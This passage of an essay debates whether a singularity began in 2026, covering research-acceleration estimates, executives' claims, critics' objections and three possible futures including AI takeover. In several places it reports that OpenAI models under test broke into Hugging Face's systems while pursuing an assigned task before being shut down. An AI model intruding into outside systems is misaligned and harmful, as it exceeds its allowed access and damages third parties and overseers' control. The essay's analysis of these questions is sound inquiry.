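The commentator nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models had a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length before answering, and coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused it. Anthropic's models showed no such jump in 2024, so the one in late 2025 might be the same gain arriving a year later. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. A one-off improvement in training would leave Anthropic at its new pace in 2027, as happened at OpenAI, whereas a feedback loop in which humans do a shrinking share of the research should raise the pace further.

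OpenAI's own combined score shows much less acceleration. It has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's version of the index, which covers the whole industry, had risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, far less than double, though the two versions aren't strictly comparable.

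OpenAI has also published figures that show a far larger jump. They give the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, tested on OpenAI's own unpublished code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

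This doesn't mean that OpenAI's research is going seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve problems. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Loss therefore misses most of the progress OpenAI made in that time.

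The recent fall may also have causes that have little to do with AI doing research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Two years of ordinary human research would then have produced results all at once, at the same time as a backlog of unused computing power became available. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. gw doesn't insist that this is the full explanation, but argues that anyone who credits AI should first rule it out.

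In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in November. All the forecasters who wrote the update now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial and deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so doubts about such estimates also apply to the forecast.

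They are less confident about broader ability, giving between a 35% and a 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. So some of them think AI will probably take over AI research while the best people are still ahead at some other kinds of work.

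## Whether a singularity without human-level AI is a true one

If AI takes over AI research while people are still better at other work, people will disagree about whether to call the result a singularity. Until recently, this was mostly a question for philosophers and futurists. But in 2026, the heads of several technology companies said that the singularity had begun or nearly begun, without claiming that machines could already do everything people can.

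### The declarations of 2026

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known declaration. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the podcast *Relentless*. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the interview in July. An essay from the year before gives a fuller idea of what he means by "singularity."

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that people were already "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. He pointed to systems that were smarter than people in many ways, scientists who said AI had made them two or three times as productive, and AI tools that were helping people build better AI. He called this use of AI tools "a larval version of recursive self-improvement," but accepted that it was different from an AI rewriting its own code unaided. He expected the change to feel manageable because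 people quickly get used to each new ability.

Some reports credited Altman with a stronger claim. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took his July remark to mean that AI could now improve itself.

In January, Elon Musk had said much the same as Altman, and he repeated it a few days before Altman's interview came out. The second time, he was replying to a post that listed five recent events in AI. The Chinese business site 华尔街见闻 reproduced the list in *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至*. Three were mathematical results, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. The other two concerned computer security, and one of them was the Hugging Face intrusion. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes a later post in which Musk wrote that AI was "already superhuman at many things," but Kurzweil's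 standard would require it to match people at everything.

In a letter to investors in August, the payments company Stripe called the singularity a fuzzy term but said it had decided that it began on 1 January 2026. Its main evidence was a huge increase in the rate at which people were starting companies. Stripe's co-founder Patrick Collison had already suggested in February that people would look back on that quarter as the singularity's first, according to Gizmodo's *What If This Was How You Found Out The Singularity Has Begun?* (2026).

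Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more cautious. He closed Google's developer conference in May by saying that people were at "the foothills of the singularity." He later told Albergotti (2026) in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* that he uses "singularity" for "the era that we're in." In June, he said that people will realise in ten years that they had been standing in the foothills (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

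Altman means the early stage of a feedback loop, Musk means a collection of superhuman abilities, Stripe means a break in business trends, and Hassabis means a period of history. None of these requires human-level AI. When Altman spoke, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave only an 11% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*. A company with AGI might delay announcing it, but the low odds suggest that few traders took his remark to mean human-level AI had arrived.

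The label can be useful to the people who apply it. TechSpot (2026) reports that Stripe used its supposed turning point to argue that it should stay private, which would make it easier to pay for acquisitions and long-term investments. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids the word "singularity" and prefers "the AI exponential".

### Finding a date on a smooth curve

In his essay, Altman describes progress as one smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This makes it hard to see why 2026 should be "the moment". Suppose capability doubles every year, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. Each year's gain equals everything achieved up to that point, so the year ahead looks as dramatic at 8 as it does at 8,000.

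Dating the singularity requires something besides the curve's shape, such as doublings that start coming faster or machines that start doing work only people could do before. Altman's "larval" loop could be a change of the second kind, since the share of AI research that machines lead rose steeply in 2026. But people have long used tools to build better tools, so he would still have to say how large the machines' share must be before the singularity starts.

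Altman's and Kurzweil's versions of the singularity are closer than Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests in contrasting Altman's gradual change with Kurzweil's unmistakable break. Kurzweil also draws a smooth curve, and Altman also expects people to merge with machines, slowly, with some of them choosing to "plug in" to brain-computer interfaces. They mostly disagree about which part of the curve to call the singularity. Kurzweil uses the word for the merger itself, as a remark quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) confirms, while Altman uses it for the climb towards something like that.

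Stripe's business data could in principle settle a date, but it would need a higher bar. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how quickly the world economy has doubled:

| Period | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| Before farming | 250,000 years |
| After farming began | 900 years |
| After the Industrial Revolution | 15 years |
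| After superhuman AI, if it brings a similar change | A month, or perhaps a week |

Stripe writes of a "quadrillion-dollar world". The world economy is now a little over $100 trillion, so a quadrillion is about three doublings away. That would take under fifty years at the industrial rate, without a singularity, and a little over three months at Hanson's monthly rate. We can't tell from a surge in new companies which of these is happening until the surge affects how fast total output grows.

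### What the critics require

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, of the University of Sydney, replied to Altman in *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). Using a definition they take from Vinge, they say that in a singularity a machine repeatedly improves itself and its intelligence exceeds that of humans. They conclude that current AI does neither. Vinge, however, also allowed for superhuman intelligence in enhanced people or in people working with computers.

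On the first feature, Riemer and Peter point out that training fixes a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, before anyone uses it. The model that broke into Hugging Face therefore learned nothing from the experience. Making a smarter model takes another training run, with new data that people have selected and tens of thousands of chips. Models help with parts of this, such as generating training data or writing code, but people start the process.

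They are right about the weights, but the explosions that Good and Drexler describe only require machines to build better successors, not to change themselves. If frozen models did all the designing, training and testing of the next frozen model, each improvement could still lead to further ones.

Their point about who starts and directs the process is much stronger. Andreas Dengel, who directs research at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, makes the same point in *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*. He says that people remain the source of innovation, and that they build better AI, which then helps them build the next generation. He thinks machines still lack continuous learning, a robust understanding of the world and a grasp of cause and effect.

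That was a fair description of AI research in 2026, when people still chose most of the goals. Dengel's claim that AI is "still far" from building its successors independently is harder to defend, because the human share of the work was shrinking quickly. He also notes that Altman was preparing OpenAI for a stock market listing and had a commercial interest in raising expectations. This is a good reason to check Altman's claims, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

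Other critics add further conditions. Brian Jackson, a director at the technology advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face were trying to finish a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. In his 2015 essay, Dennett described the singularity as the moment when AI both surpasses its creators in intelligence and takes over the world.

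The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that none of the executives has defined the term, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. This is mostly true, since even Hassabis offered only a loose definition. But Marcus also uses several standards at once. He says there is no age of abundance yet, that people could still switch the machines off, and that employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have been quietly rehiring. The first and third concern AI's effects on the economy, which might come long after an explosion had begun. Axios notes that even if progress inside the laboratories were very fast, companies would have to redesign how they work and people would have to learn when to trust the systems.

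Riemer and Peter worry that talk of a singularity misleads people about particular events. They think it makes the Hugging Face intrusion sound like a machine waking up, whereas they see it as a security failure at OpenAI. Blaming a "rogue" agent, they say, excuses the engineers. This worry is reasonable however "singularity" is defined, because a company can be responsible for poor security while also building machines that speed up research.

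### Is there a single ladder of intelligence?

Riemer and Peter's second, more radical objection is that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing." AI will outdo nearly everyone at drafting a contract or writing code, yet is hopeless at some things any child can do. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the human or the machine is more intelligent.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) had made the same argument nine years earlier. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he says that if intelligence were a single thing, people could rank animals such as squirrels, parrots, octopuses and gorillas by how much of it they have, but nobody has evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than a person at most other things. Kelly therefore thinks "smarter than humans"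 is meaningless. He compares AI with the machines of the industrial revolution, which as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut anyone, although no single machine beats an average person at everything.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is an example of this unevenness. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, had been unproved since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the proof, but also says that AIs remain "remarkably bad" at writing. A week later, in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was very intelligent but had become less useful in many ways.

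These are one writer's impressions, and taste in prose varies. Bostrom describes a clearer weakness in current AI, that it can't keep learning from experience. In The Week, he compares using it to working with a brilliant and well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job." So a machine could help prove something no mathematician had been able to prove and still be unable to learn what a new colleague picks up in a month, and it isn't obvious what level of ability to assign it.

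This doesn't make every comparison meaningless, however. Here are some invented scores for two abilities:

| | Mathematics | Learning on the job |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 5 | 5 |
| An uneven AI | 9 | 1 |
| A later AI | 9 | 6 |

Neither the person nor the uneven AI is ahead overall. But the later AI is better than the person at both abilities, and you can see this without adding the scores together or deciding which ability matters more. So "smarter than humans" can mean "better at everything humans do", which makes sense without a single scale of intelligence. That is a very demanding standard, and Kurzweil's definition of human-level AI as a machine that can do everything any human can do is demanding in the same way.

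Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, used both kinds of comparison in November when he warned that superintelligence was arriving. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him on a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field." The phrase "1,000 times smarter" requires a scale with a defined unit, but "in every field" does not.

Kelly doubts that any machine could be better at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs and a general tool can't beat specialised ones at their own jobs. This is true when size and cost are fixed, but a bigger model with more training can improve at many things at once. For example, AlphaEvolve, which uses general language models, surpassed a predecessor built on small models trained only on code. The trade-off slows progress towards a machine that is better at everything, but doesn't rule it out.

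People can also rank intelligence on a single scale by deciding how much each ability counts. Hutter describes a mathematical measure that does this. It averages an agent's expected performance across every environment it might face, giving simpler environments more weight. The result is a number between 0 and 1 for any person, animal or machine.

But the weights can determine who scores higher. If mathematics and learning on the job count equally, the person and the uneven AI in the table both score 5. If mathematics counts for 60%, the AI scores 5.8 and the person still scores 5. If learning counts for 60%, the AI's score falls to 4.2. Hutter's preference for simple environments is principled, but it doesn't determine how much a proof should count relative to a month's experience in an office.

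Riemer and Peter's objection therefore weakens the idea that a singularity has to wait for human-level AI. If intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale, there is no single point at which a machine reaches human level. The term would then have to mean either matching people at everything, which is a demanding standard, or having a particular list of abilities.

The objection also damages their own case against Altman. They say that current AI fails to exceed human intelligence, and then that the comparison makes no sense. If it makes no sense, a machine can neither pass nor fail it. That leaves their other condition, self-improvement. People can ask whether each generation of machines does more of the work of building the next, and does it better, without ranking overall intelligence.

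Kelly's view leaves room for an explosion of this kind too. He lists two dozen types of mind that might one day exist, and one of them could create a greater mind that could create a greater one still. He expects every ability to have a limit and thinks the result would look more like the Cambrian explosion, when many new forms of animal appeared, than like a nuclear explosion. But progress could be fast enough to leave people behind long before any ability reached its limit.

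### Three possible futures

Because people use the word in different ways, it helps to apply several meanings to the same events. Consider three possible futures:

- **Uneven AI closes the research loop.** Machines do all AI research, and each generation speeds up the next. People are still better at some other things, such as writing novels.
- **Weaker AI takes control and then stagnates.** Systems that feel nothing, and are worse than people at most things, run services nobody can live without. People can't get control back, and nothing more intelligent ever follows.
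- **Human-level AI brings no acceleration.** Machines match people at everything, but each improvement is so much harder to find than the last that progress doesn't speed up.

| | Uneven AI closes the loop | Weaker AI takes control | Human-level AI, no acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Yes | No | No |
| Unpredictability | Yes, where machines are ahead | Partly | Partly |
| Intelligence explosion | Yes, while progress keeps speeding up | No | No |
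| Kurzweil's merger | Not necessarily | No | Not yet |
| Loss of human control | Possible | Yes | Not necessarily |

The first future fits the term "singularity" best. Kurzweil would still not call it one until people had merged with the machines, and the computers' owner might never lose control of them.

An intelligence explosion might soon fill the gaps in AI's abilities, perhaps within months. "A singularity without human-level AI" would then describe only how the singularity began. Such quick progress seems likely for weaknesses that more research can fix. It is less likely for abilities that nobody bothered to give machines, or that machines could only acquire slowly, such as skills that take years of practice in the physical world.

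In the second future, people lose control but there is no runaway progress. Such a world might not even be unpredictable. A simple program that controlled the food supply might follow the same few rules every day, and people might know exactly what it would do next but be unable to stop it. Ulam's idea of an end to human affairs as people knew them fits this future quite well, but Dennett's description doesn't, because the machines never surpass their creators. Hutter says that a process which stops well before physical limits may count only as a "phase transition", a sudden change to a new state that then settles down. He had in mind an explosion that stalls, but the term also suits this case. "Takeover" is a plainer term and makes the danger clear.

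The third future is the only one in which human-level AI definitely arrives, and it doesn't clearly count as a singularity under any of the five meanings. Society would still change enormously, because machines would compete with people for every job. But Kurzweil calls this stage a precursor. Human-level AI may be a cause of the singularity, but none of the five meanings is about human-level AI itself.

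In 2026 AI was at most near the start of the first future. The technology executive Robert Szczerba, quoted in The Week, thinks Altman may be right that a gentler singularity is under way but sees no evidence of "a runaway cycle beyond human control." Both can be true, because change can speed up without an explosion or a loss of control.

### Who would notice?

All of these tests depend on somebody being able to tell whether the event has happened, and Hutter questions that. He imagines a society of software minds running on ever-faster computers and asks what people outside it would see.

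At first they could follow events. Later they might have to record them and study the recordings in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Eventually they might not recognise any intelligence, because efficient minds would compress their information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise.

The minds inside might not notice anything either. If they and their surroundings speed up by the same amount, their lives feel the same as before, except that the world outside seems to slow down. If the extra computing power goes into creating more minds, each mind is no more intelligent than before, although the society as a whole might achieve more, as an ant colony achieves more than an ant. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has really happened if neither the minds inside nor the observers outside experience it.

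People outside the computers could measure the speedup without experiencing it. With a clock, they could tell that the society was solving a year's worth of problems in a day, provided they could recognise the solutions.

The choice of measure matters, though. Hutter gives the example of a chess program whose skill, I, rises steadily towards perfect play, which counts as 1. On that scale nothing explodes. But someone could equally well report 1/(1 − I):

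| Skill, I | 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |

The second measure goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect play, although the program and its games are the same under both measures. Hutter thinks the first measure is more natural here. For AI research, it is safer to use quantities that mean something on their own, such as how many months a given improvement takes.

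With uneven AI, unlike in Hutter's scenario, people would lose track of some subjects but not others. Something like this has already happened with the Riemann proof. The first version was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A person reading a line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take more than eight years to finish it. People could therefore know that the proof was correct long before anyone could follow it. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, which the same person could read in about two weeks, so mathematicians could now try to understand it.

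Observers also disagree about how much such events matter. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* reports that Anthropic's shares fell after the proof. In the letter, the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner says the gap between the AI companies and the markets is the widest since ChatGPT appeared. He has a large stake in Anthropic and would profit if investors came to agree with him. Share prices fall for many reasons, but many mathematicians and many investors clearly drew different conclusions from the same news.

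Bostrom compares the singularity to falling into a black hole. Someone who crosses the event horizon can never return, but everything looks the same at the moment of crossing. Altman used the same image when he said people were already past the event horizon. The comparison can't support his claim, because if both sides of the horizon look alike, how things look now is no evidence that we have crossed it. Physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon is from its mass, but nobody can do anything similar for AI.

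Hassabis's version is easier to check, since in ten years people will know whether the foothills led to a singularity. Marcus's claim that people can still switch the machines off is even easier to check, because they can try it. OpenAI successfully switched off the models that broke into Hugging Face. But those models were being tested and nobody relied on them, so the result is weak evidence about whether people could switch off a system that hospitals or banks could no longer do without.
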